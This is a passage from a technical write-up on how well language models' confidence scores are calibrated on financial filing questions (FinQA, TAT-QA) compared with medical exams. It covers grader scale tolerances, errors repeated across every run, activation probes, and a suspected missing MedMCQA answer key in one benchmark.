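These figures count an answer as wrong if it failed Wang's automatic grader. Besides allowing a 2% tolerance, the grader accepts answers that are off by a factor of 100 or 1,000 in either direction. Between 58% and 61% of the correct FinQA answers passed only through this allowance for scale, mostly because the model gave a percentage where the answer key has a decimal. Wang checked these matches and found that in 96% to 98% of them the question asked for a percentage or ratio, and that the experts had nearly always written their own answer in percent too, so accepting them is clearly right. Without the allowance, Qwen3-8B's accuracy would have fallen from 70% to below 30%. When comparing calibration on FinQA between two papers, it is therefore worth checking first whether their graders treat scale the same way.

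The rule can also accept wrong answers. A model that answers 125% when the correct answer is 12.5% passes, because 125 × 0.001 is 0.125. Such cases seem to be rare on FinQA, where matches that depend on the unit in the filing, mostly by a factor of a thousand, make up 0.9% to 1.4% of answers. On TAT-QA they make up 2.9% to 5.1%, which is a lot compared with the confidently wrong share of 4% to 7%. If all these matches were unanimous errors, the confidently wrong share on TAT-QA could be nearly twice as high.

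Wang also had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, regrade 120 answers. It agreed with the grader on 90% of the answers marked right and 93% of those marked wrong. From this, Wang estimates that 4% to 6% of the labels are still wrong, about equally in both directions. That error rate is too low to explain the result for Qwen3-8B. Even if 6% of all answers were correct but marked wrong, and all of those were unanimous, about 15% of the model's unanimous answers would still be errors. The check doesn't cover mistakes in FinQA's own answer key, so a model that gives the right answer every time to a question with a wrong key will count as confidently wrong.

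### Why repeated runs agree on a wrong number

Self-consistency measures how much a model's answers agree with each other, and they can agree on a wrong answer. *Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering* (Tan, Seng and colleagues, 2025) reprints a TAT-QA question that shows how easily this could happen. The table lists "Other assets" of $18,111 thousand in 2019 and $9,521 thousand in 2018, and "Total other assets" of $140,964 thousand and $111,749 thousand. The question asks for the change in other assets, and the answer key gives 8,590. When the researchers asked a model to criticise this correct answer, it used the totals and changed the answer to 29,215.

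A model that misreads a question will probably misread it the same way in most runs, since every run starts from the same text. If the misreading leads it to subtract the wrong pair of numbers, the subtraction is no harder, so nothing later in the calculation reveals the mistake. Repeating the question is better at catching errors that vary between runs, such as slips in long division.

The sampling settings also push runs towards agreement. Wang drew the eight answers at a temperature of 0.7, which exaggerates the model's preferences, and with a cut-off that keeps only the likeliest tokens that together hold 80% of the probability. Suppose a model is torn between two rows, the choice comes down to one token, and the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. In the usual order of these steps, temperature comes first and turns 0.75 into

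$$\frac{0.75^{1/0.7}}{0.75^{1/0.7} + 0.25^{1/0.7}} \approx 0.83.$$

This is above 0.80, so the cut-off removes the second row. All eight runs will use the first row, and the score will be 1 even though the model gave the second row a one-in-four chance. More randomness would probably have produced fewer errors on which all eight runs agreed. But Llama-3.1-8B had the same settings and its answers varied far more, so the settings are only part of the explanation.

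Larger models may not fix this. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen and Llama models 15 times on general science and trivia questions. As the models grew from 1 or 3 billion parameters to about 70 billion, errors that varied between runs became much rarer, while errors that were the same in every run stayed about as common or became slightly more so. If that holds for filings, self-consistency will miss a growing share of the remaining mistakes. Wang's results fit the pattern, since the most accurate model had the most unanimous errors, but three models are weak evidence.

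Tan, Sun and colleagues don't know what causes these errors, but suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. They found that different models seldom share these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating one. Checking an answer with a model from another family should therefore catch more of these errors than running the first model again, although no one seems to have tested this on FinQA.

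### Which mistakes go unnoticed

FinQA comes with the expert's calculation for each question, and Wang used it to sort the errors mechanically. For the question about expenses that grew from 480 to 540, the correct answer is 12.5%. A model makes a computation error if it has both figures but gets the wrong result, such as by dividing by 540 and answering 11.1%. It makes a selection error if it misses one of the figures, perhaps because it took the wrong row or year. Answering −12.5% is a sign error, and answering 1.25% is a scale error, which means the answer is off by a power of ten that the grader doesn't accept. Wang also counted abstentions, in which the model wrote that the filing didn't contain the figure.

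Wang then tested how well two kinds of signal separated each type of unanimous error from the unanimous right answers. The first kind, output signals, consists of token probabilities and P(True), the model's check of its own answer, which a small trained program combines. The second comes from a probe, another small program that uses the model's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes internally for each token. Wang took the activations from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, averaged them over the answer and trained the probe to predict whether the answer was right.

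| Error type | Share of unanimous errors | AUROC, output signals | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 38–53% | 0.50–0.56 | 0.70–0.74 |
| Selection | 27–38% | 0.57–0.69 | 0.66–0.76 |
| Sign | 11–12% | 0.47–0.61 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Scale | 3–4% | 0.68–0.73 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Abstention | 4–10% | 0.84–0.96 | 0.83–0.98 |

The ranges cover all three models, except that Llama-3.1-8B had too few scale errors and abstentions to calculate an AUROC. The output signals were close to chance at detecting computation errors, the most common type. They did well only on abstentions, which a person would spot without them.

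Computation errors include both arithmetic slips and wrong operations, and Wang's sorting can't separate the two. Tan, Seng and colleagues at American Express extracted the equations from a model's answer, evaluated them in Python and gave the results back to the model. On FinQA, this raised the accuracy of an open model with 70 billion parameters from 64% to 72%, but a stronger closed model only improved from 74% to 75%. So arithmetic slips seem to explain few of the stronger model's errors, and most of the rest probably come from choosing the wrong figures or the wrong operation.

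The probe's scores should be compared with a baseline higher than the usual 0.5. Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and it still reached an AUROC of 0.625 from surface features of the text. The probes on trained models did modestly better, reaching 0.70 to 0.77 over all unanimous FinQA answers, while the best single output signal reached 0.55 to 0.62.

A probe that used activations from before the model had written anything still reached 0.70 to 0.73. Those activations could reflect only the question and the page, so much of what the probes detect is probably which questions the model tends to get wrong. On TAT-QA, the probe's advantage was smaller, and for two of the three models it could be due to chance, because there were only 44 to 74 unanimous errors per model.

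The probe's score ranks answers but is not a calibrated probability. Wang trained it with right and wrong answers weighted equally, so when 70% of answers are right, an answer that scores 0.5 has about a 70% chance of being right. The probe also ranked answers less well on a dataset it wasn't trained on. When Wang trained it on FinQA and used it on TAT-QA, or the reverse, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below that of the output signals on the new set. The probe also needs the model's activations, so it can't be used with commercial models that return only text.

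### Checking one answer in five

Suppose Qwen3-8B answers 1,000 FinQA questions, gets about 301 wrong, and staff have time to check 200 of the answers. If they picked at random, they would find about 60 of the errors. Based on Wang's figures, they would find about 111 (37%) by checking the answers with the lowest P(True), and about 135 (45%) by checking those with the lowest probe score. Even with the probe, about 166 of the 800 unchecked answers (21%) would be wrong.

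For Gemma-2-9B, the same amount of checking found 32% of the errors when answers were ranked by P(True) and 44% when they were ranked by the probe. The probe hardly helped with Llama-3.1-8B, whose output signals were already informative (38%, compared with 36% for P(True)). The differences were larger for unanimous errors alone, with rankings based on output signals finding 7% to 25% of them and the probe finding 26% to 40%.

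These figures assume that a person who checks a wrong answer always notices the error. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers found only 44% to 61% of the errors planted in Chinese financial documents, depending on the type of error. Checking one number against one page is easier than searching a whole document, so people should miss a smaller share of errors here, but they will still miss some.

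### Asking the model whether it is sure

Tan, Seng and colleagues used a simpler signal. After a model answered, a second prompt told it to keep its answer if it was very confident and to update it otherwise. They counted the answers it kept as confident. They tested two models, which American Express did not name, on the 717 numerical questions in TAT-QA's development set and the 883 in FinQA's.

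| | TAT-QA, open model | TAT-QA, closed model | FinQA, open model | FinQA, closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90.9% | 91.8% | 77.5% | 88.9% |
| Right when confident | 75.9% | 87.0% | 69.8% | 75.0% |
| Right when not confident | 41.9% | 72.2% | 37.9% | 54.5% |

ECE cannot be calculated for a yes-or-no signal, but at least a quarter of the FinQA answers it marked as very confident were wrong. On TAT-QA, 13% of the stronger model's confident answers were wrong, compared with 24% of the weaker model's. The gap was smaller on FinQA (25% against 30%). The grading was stricter than Wang's, because an answer had to equal the key or round to it, and some of these errors may be small rounding differences.

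For the closed model, the last row appears to count the final answers, after any update, which hides how weak the confidence signal was on FinQA. The second look lowered the model's overall accuracy there from 74.0% to 72.7%. The figures imply that about two-thirds of the answers it doubted had been right the first time. Checking only the doubted answers, 11% of the total, would have found about 15% of the original errors, hardly better than checking the same number at random. On TAT-QA, the doubted answers were 8% of the total and contained roughly 24% of the errors. Both estimates rest on fewer than 100 doubted answers, but like Wang's results, they suggest that confidence is more useful on the easier set.

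### Few ECE figures for current models

Few ECE values have been published for FinQA and TAT-QA. The main source is the benchmark by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, which covers both sets along with medical questions. No values seem to have been published for FinanceBench, another set of questions about filings, or for the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on any of the three sets.

Finance researchers have mostly studied other kinds of uncertainty. Zhao, Sun and Xu (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Financial Foundation Models*, distinguish six things that can be uncertain, including whether the evidence is valid, whether the reasoning follows from it, what the market will do and which action is best. They found 24 studies with measurements on financial data. Eleven dealt with documents, and nine of those checked claims against evidence. Only one estimated confidence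 directly, and one used repeated runs. Forecasting has its own calibration tests, such as the one Ghosh and Devarakonda (2026) propose in *FinBench*.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that several runs can agree on a wrong answer, and that a confidence score can't show whether the answer came from the right document. FinQA avoids the second problem by supplying the right page. If an analyst's system has to find the page first, it will also make search errors, which none of the FinQA figures include.

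The closest results for stated confidence come from ordinary tables. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, and found expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.23 and 0.30. GPT-4o stated 99.5% confidence on average but was right 76% of the time, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.52). Gemini 2.5 Flash was about equally overconfident, but its AUROC was 0.81, so its less confident answers were more likely to be wrong. GPT-4o's calibration error was lower on medical exams, at 0.13 or less, although those tests used different prompts.

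Calibration looks worse on financial charts and scanned documents. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models that can read images, with 8 to 27 billion parameters. When the models assessed their own answers in a separate prompt, ECE ranged from 0.35 to 0.58, only slightly better than the 0.39 to 0.66 they would have scored by claiming certainty on every answer. Between 87% and 94% of the wrong answers had a confidence score above 0.8. Many of these errors probably came from misreading the image, and FinQA's typed tables don't test image reading.

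Calibration errors on financial text tasks that require no calculation are closer to those on medical exams. *Op-Fed* (2025) had models classify sentences from meetings of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee and state their confidence. On two tasks, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.20 and 0.14 for GPT-5, 0.09 and 0.17 for Claude Opus 4.1, and 0.13 and 0.06 for the much smaller GPT-5 nano.

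*ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent commercial models with any financial calibration figures. It is a test of financial research from a group led by the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, with 80 public questions that have checkable answers. Many of the questions require finding and combining sources. The researchers squared the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averaged them and took the square root, which gives a figure at least as high as ECE on the same bins. Each bin held only ten answers, so even a perfectly calibrated model would typically score 10 to 15 points.

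| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.5% | 39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.5% | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.5% | 76 |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw | 58.8% | 46 |

A model's calibration error is at least the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7's average confidence was therefore at most 62%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's could have been as high as 93%.

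OpenClaw, a program that lets a model search the web and use other tools, more than doubled GPT-5.5's accuracy, to 58.8%, but barely reduced its calibration error, which was still 46 points. That is no better than the error of about 44 points that 100% confidence on every answer would give at the same accuracy, with bins of ten.

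## What happens when one study tests both kinds of question?

A fair comparison of calibration on medical and financial questions gives the same models both kinds and measures their confidence in the same way. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did this with six models, but we can't tell from their results which kind of question gives better calibrated scores, because the grading looks unreliable. They found much worse calibration on MedMCQA, the medical set, than on FinQA, the financial one, which is surprising given how well some models do on medical exams and how often small models repeat wrong answers about filings. The MedMCQA result is probably not real, because they seem to have graded the answers without a usable answer key. The FinQA grades look doubtful too.

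### Six models and six test sets

All six are reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. They are also open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The smallest, Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning, has about 4 billion parameters, and the largest, QwQ-32B, has about 33 billion. The researchers collected 347,496 pieces of written working, which they call reasoning traces, and recorded whether each ended in the right answer.

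They then trained small programs, called confidence estimators, to predict the verdict. They used 1,000 training questions from each of ten sets, including MedQA and TAT-QA. The test questions came from six other sets, including 6,150 questions from MedMCQA and 1,138 from FinQA. The remaining test questions covered competition mathematics, law and reasoning puzzles, or came from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of many academic subjects.

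Most of the estimators use the model's activations at each step of its reasoning. Others use only token probabilities or only the text of the reasoning trace. For comparison, the researchers also asked each model to state its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". They left out self-consistency because it requires generating several long traces for every question.

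The table shows averages over the six models for stated confidence and five of the estimators. The last column is calculated from the published averages and excludes MedMCQA.

| Source of the score | AUROC, all six sets | ECE, all six sets | ECE, MedMCQA | ECE, other five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 | 0.490 | 0.24 |
| Activations at the last step (PHSV) | 0.598 | 0.197 | 0.406 | 0.16 |
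| Token probabilities (TLCC-CONV) | 0.639 | 0.178 | 0.378 | 0.14 |
| Activations at all steps (SFHS-Conv) | 0.653 | 0.165 | 0.457 | 0.11 |
| Activations, with steps linked in order (GNN-SB-GCN) | 0.653 | 0.150 | 0.465 | 0.09 |
| Text of the trace, divided into steps (ETTIN-HGA) | 0.670 | 0.148 | 0.487 | 0.08 |

ETTIN-HGA had the lowest average ECE of all the estimators. A simpler version that doesn't use the division into steps had the highest AUROC (0.672) but a slightly higher ECE (0.160). Khanmohammadi and colleagues treat this trade-off between ranking and calibration as their main finding.

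MedMCQA has a large effect on these averages. It is one of six test sets but contributes 55% of ETTIN-HGA's total calibration error. On MMLU-Pro, which is also multiple-choice and includes 807 health questions, the same estimator had an ECE of 0.05 and an AUROC of 0.78.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe the reliability curves for MedMCQA as flat and poorly aligned. They describe calibration on FinQA as moderate, with large differences between methods. For Phi-4-mini, ECE on FinQA was 0.34 for stated confidence, 0.35 for token probabilities and 0.18 for the estimator that links steps in order. For ETTIN-HGA, the averages over all six models imply an ECE of at most 0.36 on FinQA, compared with 0.49 on MedMCQA.

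Stated confidence doesn't fit this description, though. Average accuracy was similar on the two sets (26% on MedMCQA and 29% on FinQA), so Brier scores can be roughly compared between them. ETTIN-HGA scored much better on FinQA (0.21) than on MedMCQA (0.46), but stated confidence did no better on FinQA (0.49) than on MedMCQA (0.45). At these accuracies, the mix of right and wrong answers can account for at most 0.19 of the 0.49 on FinQA. Miscalibration must account for at least 0.30, and ECE must be at least that high too, because squaring a gap between 0 and 1 never makes it larger.

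The estimators may have done better on FinQA because of their training. They had seen many TAT-QA answers marked wrong, and could have learned to give lower scores to answers about company reports. Most of the models did well on MedQA, so the same training would have taught the estimators to give medical answers high scores.

### Accuracy close to guessing

The MedMCQA result looks suspicious as soon as we compare the models' accuracy on the four medical and financial sets.

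| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | TAT-QA | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning | 32% | 23% | 50% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78% | 28% | 66% | 37% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83% | 29% | 66% | 36% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 72% | 23% | 22% | 3% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 67% | 26% | 57% | 34% |

QwQ-32B got 28% on MedMCQA and 37% on FinQA. Random guessing would give about 25% on MedMCQA, and all six models scored within five points of that. Qwen3-14B got 83% on licensing exam questions, so a lack of medical knowledge probably doesn't explain its near-chance score on MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian entrance exams.

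Much weaker models than these six have done better on MedMCQA. Pal and colleagues, who made the dataset, run a leaderboard for the same test questions. BERT, a small language model several generations older than the six, got 33% accuracy, and Codex, an OpenAI model, got 60% in 2022.

Scores on questions with public answers are also higher. Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, used Qwen3-8B, one of the six models, without letting it reason. Small trained programs compared the model's internal representation of each question with those of the options and picked the closest match. This method scored 46% on 3,842 development-set questions. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report 28% for the same model with full reasoning, but Mantha's programs had the advantage of training on about 134,000 MedMCQA questions. Mantha also cites development-set scores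 of 57.6% for Flan-PaLM and 72.3% for Med-PaLM 2, two older Google models without such programs.

Mantha used the MedMCQA development set, probably because the public copy of the test questions has no answers. *The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models react to reordered options, also used the development set. It kept only questions whose "cop" (correct option) field was not −1, the value that marks a missing answer.

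Khanmohammadi and colleagues write that they used all 6,150 MedMCQA test questions and took the answers from the "cop" field. In January 2026, their code page listed the public copy of the dataset as the source and mentioned no correction. If that copy had no answers, the verdicts on MedMCQA are invalid.

This is an inference. The researchers could have obtained the real answers some other way, although neither the paper nor the code page mentions one. But the inference explains why six very different models all ended up near 25% more easily than any other explanation I can think of.

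A programming error could have hidden the problem. The researchers' code is in Python, where position −1 in a list means the last item. A script that looked up item −1 in the list A, B, C, D would treat D as the correct answer to every question, and a model's accuracy would then be the share of questions on which it chose D. This would also explain why some models' accuracy is so far from 25%. With nearly 6,000 questions, random verdicts should rarely put accuracy more than about one point from 25%, but Qwen3-14B's is four points above.

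The researchers released the models' responses and the verdicts, so anyone can check whether all the MedMCQA answers judged correct have the same letter.

### Why a missing key gives a flat line

Suppose the letters in the answer key are random and have nothing to do with the questions. Whatever letter the model picks, and however confident it is, it has a one-in-four chance of matching the key:

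$$P(\text{match} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = \tfrac{1}{4} \quad \text{for every } p.$$

On a reliability diagram, this is a horizontal line at 25%. The AUROC is 0.5, because the matching answers are a random sample of all the answers. The ECE is the average distance between the confidence scores and 0.25, so it would be 0.75 for a model that knew every answer and always gave 100% confidence, and zero for a model that knew nothing and always gave 25%.

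If the answer key were D for every question, the line's height would equal the share of the model's answers that were D. The line would still be nearly flat, unless the model was more confident in some letters than in others.

The published results fit this well. Most estimators had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.53 on MedMCQA. The small excess over 0.5 could come from traces that stopped before reaching an answer, because these would count as wrong under any answer key and an estimator could learn to give them low scores.

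Random verdicts would also explain why the estimators ranked differently on MedMCQA. ETTIN-HGA had the lowest ECE in the table on the other five sets but nearly the highest on MedMCQA. Token probabilities did worse than most estimators on the other sets but best on MedMCQA. When about 25% of answers are marked right at every confidence level, ECE mostly measures how high the scores are, so an estimator that gives lower scores will look better calibrated even if its scores are unrelated to which answers are right.

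ETTIN-HGA's scores on MedMCQA must have averaged about 0.75, since accuracy was 26% and ECE was 0.487. If the models really got 70% of the questions right, those scores were only about 5 points too high on average. We don't know the models' real accuracy, but the published ECE is no reason to think the scores were badly calibrated.

### The effect of a few wrong verdicts

Even a small share of wrong verdicts can distort calibration. Suppose a grader makes random mistakes and reverses a share $e$ of the verdicts, turning right into wrong and wrong into right. A true accuracy of $a$ then appears as

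$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = a + e(1-2a).$$

If 5% of the verdicts are reversed, measured accuracy falls more for a more accurate model. An accuracy of 95% appears as 90.5%, 70% appears as 68%, and 50% stays at 50%.

The same formula applies to each group of answers with similar confidence. When a perfectly calibrated model gives confidence $p$, it appears too confident by $e(2p-1)$. If 5% of the verdicts are wrong and the model's scores average 0.90, with none below 0.5, its ECE will appear to be 0.04 when it is really zero. Boie and colleagues found an ECE of 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MedMCQA, so a 5% error rate in the verdicts could account for much of it.

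The same rate of grading errors lowers measured accuracy more for strong models on medical exams than for weaker models on filings. Wang estimated that 4% to 6% of the verdicts on FinQA answers were wrong. That rate lowers measured accuracy by about two points for a model with 70% accuracy, and would lower it by four or five for a model with 95% accuracy on MedQA.

Errors in the answer key behave slightly differently from mistakes by the grader. If the key gives the wrong option, every right answer to that question counts as wrong, but a wrong answer counts as right only if it happens to be the option in the key. Suppose a share $k$ of the keys in a four-option test are wrong, and the errors are spread evenly over the other three options. If a model's mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the key, its accuracy appears as

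$$a(1-k) + (1-a)\frac{k}{3} = 0.25 + (a-0.25)\left(1-\frac{4k}{3}\right).$$

Wrong keys therefore pull measured accuracy towards 25%, whereas random reversals pull it towards 50%. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a true accuracy of 95% is measured as 90.3%. If the keys are random letters, 75% of them are wrong, the last bracket is zero, and any true accuracy is measured as 25%, which gives the same flat line as before.

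On questions that require a number, a wrong answer will almost never match a wrong key by chance, so measured accuracy is $a(1-k)$. But if the model and the person who wrote the key make the same mistake, such as reading the same wrong row of a table, the model gets credit for a wrong answer.

Grading errors can distort AUROC even more than ECE. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right and 5% of the verdicts are reversed at random, then on average 47.5 right answers count as wrong and 2.5 wrong answers count as right. Half of the 95 answers that now count as wrong are actually right. The model had good reason to be confident in those, and no confidence score could separate them from the other right answers. A true AUROC of 0.90 would therefore appear to be about 0.70.

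A low AUROC on a medical exam isn't enough to show that a strong model's confidence is uninformative. Someone needs to check the wrong answers first, especially those with high confidence. A doctor could check all 95 wrong answers in a few days.

### Why was accuracy on FinQA so low?

The FinQA verdicts may have a different problem. Qwen3-8B scored 37% in this study but 70% in Wang's, even with its reasoning mode switched off. Wang's different selection of FinQA questions is unlikely to account for the 33-point difference.

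One possible cause is strict matching of percentages and decimals. Without Wang's allowance for scale, Qwen3-8B would have scored less than 30%. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had GPT-5-nano check whether the result at each step exactly matched the answer key, and then whether the final answer matched, but they gave it no guidance on percentages, units or rounding. An accuracy of 37% is between Wang's results with and without the allowance, as we would expect if GPT-5-nano accepted some answers in percent and rejected others.

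The researchers support this kind of grading with an earlier finding that GPT-4's verdicts differed from people's by 4.5% on average. But agreement on ordinary questions is weak evidence that GPT-4 can grade a set where more than half of the right answers may be on a different scale from the answer key. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not use expert human graders.

If strict matching is the cause, it would severely distort the calibration results. Suppose Qwen3-8B got 70% of the questions right, but the grader rejected enough correct answers to lower its score to 37%. If the grader rejected the same share of correct answers at every confidence level, answers with 90% confidence and 90% accuracy would be scored as 48% accurate, and the model would look extremely overconfident because of how it writes percentages.

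Another possible cause is the limit on response length. The researchers stopped each response at 4,096 tokens, and a reasoning model can use that many before it gives an answer. But this is unlikely to be the main cause for the Qwen3 models. Qwen3-14B's traces averaged 22 steps on competition mathematics and only 6 on FinQA, yet it got 94% of the mathematics right and 36% of FinQA. If the limit were cutting off its FinQA answers, it should have cut off far more of its mathematics answers. The researchers dropped some failed responses before calculating accuracy, which may hide part of the effect, but they kept about 90% of this model's mathematics responses.

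Magistral-Small got 3% on FinQA, 4% on competition mathematics and 14% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but 72% on MedQA. Strict matching of percentages can't explain the GSM8K score. To stop the model from repeating itself, the researchers used a strong frequency penalty, which makes a token less likely each time it appears. Calculations reuse the same digits and symbols, so the penalty could have damaged them while leaving medical answers mostly intact. The output limit could also have contributed, since about three-quarters of the steps in the model's FinQA traces contained no result.

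None of these causes is certain. To test them, someone could regrade the published responses with a rule that allows for scale, count the traces that stop at the limit, and rerun Magistral-Small without the penalty. Until then, the FinQA figures are weak evidence about calibration on financial questions.

### What would make the comparison fair?

The simplest fix is to run the six models on MedMCQA's 4,183 development questions and regrade FinQA, allowing for differences in scale. Researchers would still need to say which development questions they used, because the same model could get a different ECE on each selection. Guan and colleagues kept the 2,816 questions labeled as having a single correct answer, while Mantha removed duplicates and questions with options such as "all of the above", which left 3,842.

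MMLU-Pro would allow a quicker comparison using existing data. Its test set includes 807 questions on health, 788 on business and 843 on economics, all multiple-choice and graded by matching letters. Calculating ECE separately for health and business would show whether the subject makes much difference when the answer format and grading rule stay the same, though it would not cover questions about company filings.

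A direct comparison of medical exams and financial filings would need to keep more things fixed. The researchers would have to use the same version of each model, with the same settings and the same limit on reasoning, and ask for confidence with the same prompt. They would also have to match the answer formats, either by giving the financial questions four options or by removing the options from the medical ones. Ideally they would run the comparison both ways, since each change alters the questions differently.

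A study that tests both kinds of question should also treat failed responses the same way on both sets. Khanmohammadi and colleagues dropped about 6.5% of all responses, mostly because they were empty or stuck in a loop, but the share varied widely. On FinQA, they dropped 14% of Phi-4-mini's responses and only 2% of QwQ-32B's. A clinic or an investment firm would still have to deal with those questions, so it makes more sense to count the failures as wrong, or at least to report them separately.

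Accuracy should also be similar on the two sets, or a difference in ECE could reflect only a difference in difficulty. Researchers could choose medical and financial questions on which a different model is about equally accurate. If they chose questions based on the tested model's mistakes, the result would depend partly on which ones it got right or wrong by chance.

Finally, both sets need enough questions. Suppose a model gets 80% right on both the 1,273 MedQA test questions and the 1,147 FinQA test questions. Chance could easily make its measured overconfidence differ by about three percentage points between the two sets. The sets are therefore large enough to confirm a gap of ten points, but not to tell an average overconfidence of 6 points from one of 8.

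## How much of the difference is explained by difficulty?

Difficulty alone can produce a large gap in calibration between a medical exam and a harder set of questions about company filings. Expected calibration error (ECE) rises when a model gets more questions wrong without becoming less confident, and most models lower their confidence too little on hard questions. But difficulty can't explain everything, because models with nearly the same accuracy on the same questions can have very different ECEs.

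### Why ECE depends on accuracy

ECE can never be smaller than the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy. As in the Brier score, $p_i$ is the confidence score of answer $i$ and $y_i$ is the outcome, 1 or 0. As *Beyond ECE* (2026) shows, the size of each bin cancels out of the formula for ECE, which leaves the first expression below:

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl|\sum_{i \in B_m}(p_i - y_i)\Bigr| \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\Bigl|\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)\Bigr| = |\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}|.$$

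The inequality holds because overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another when the overall gap is calculated, but not when ECE is. If every bin errs in the same direction, nothing cancels and the two figures are equal. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves more generally that sorting scores into bins never raises the measured error, and the overall gap is the case with a single bin.

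A model that always gives 90% confidence would have an ECE of 0.02 on a set where it gets 88% right and 0.20 on a set where it gets 70% right, even though its confidence is the same on both. Its Brier score would also get worse, from 0.106 to 0.25, while its AUROC would be 0.5 on both sets.

Real models vary their confidence, but the same thing happens. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider a model whose average confidence is $\mu_1$ on right answers and $\mu_0$ on wrong ones. If it is overconfident in every bin and has accuracy $a$, then

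$$\text{ECE} = \mu_0 - a(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0).$$

If a model is 95% confident in its right answers and 85% confident in its wrong ones, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.058 at 88% accuracy and 0.22 at 70%. The 18-point drop in accuracy adds 16 points of calibration error, even though the model is still ten points more confident when it is right.

Yang and colleagues also compared eight pairs of models, or of settings for one model, on five general question sets. The more accurate member of a pair tended to have a larger advantage in ECE when the gap in accuracy was larger (a correlation of −0.67). Controlling for accuracy often changed which member looked better calibrated, especially when the two differed in accuracy by more than ten points. Accuracy on medical and financial question sets can easily differ by that much.

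### Eleven models on easy and hard questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested five reasoning models and six of what they call chat models, all from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones.

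One of the hard sets had 86 logic questions from the US law school admission test. GPT-4o got 36% of them right with an average confidence of 86%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97% right with 98% confidence, so the same questions were hard for one model and easy for another. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, GPT-o3 got 98% right but was only 76% confident.

The prompt may account for some of the underconfidence on easy sets. The models had to give a probability for every option on the science, reading and logic questions, and Omar and colleagues used the same method when they found strong models underconfident on medical exams. The prompt can't explain the overconfidence on the logic questions, because it was the same as on the science and reading questions.

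LifeEval, a test that Michael and colleagues designed themselves, avoids this problem by changing only the difficulty. The model learns the sex of an American and the age that person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the real chance. For a guess of age $k$ and a margin of $r$ years, it is

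$$\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i,$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that the person lives to age $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age.

With a margin of one year, the models were 34% confident on average, and the real chance was 10%. With a margin of 20 years, they were 81% confident, and the real chance was 92%. The real chance rose by 82 points, but confidence rose by only 46.

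| Model | Average real chance | Average confidence | ECE | Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

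The last column would be 0 for a model whose confidence fell as much as its real chance of being right, and 1 for a model whose confidence didn't change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 was about 80% confident whatever the margin. The column's average was 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models.

Some of the reasoning models probably recalled the life tables. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, one of the 11 tested models, to check all the answers for signs of this. It found strong evidence in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, but in fewer than 1% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's answers and fewer than 1% of its own. Both Claude models still adjusted their confidence much better than most of the chat models. Because Claude Sonnet 4 is not an independent judge of its own answers, the figure for Claude Sonnet 3.7 is better evidence that a model can adjust its confidence well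 without recalling the tables.

Stated confidence on LifeEval was a multiple of five in 91% of the chat models' answers and 61% of the reasoning models'. Bentegeac and colleagues saw the same pattern on medical exams. Rounding to the nearest five moves a score by at most 2.5 points, so it can't explain the 25 points of overconfidence at a margin of one year. Because of the rounding, though, a threshold of 92% will usually accept the same answers as one of 95%.

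### The hard-easy effect in people

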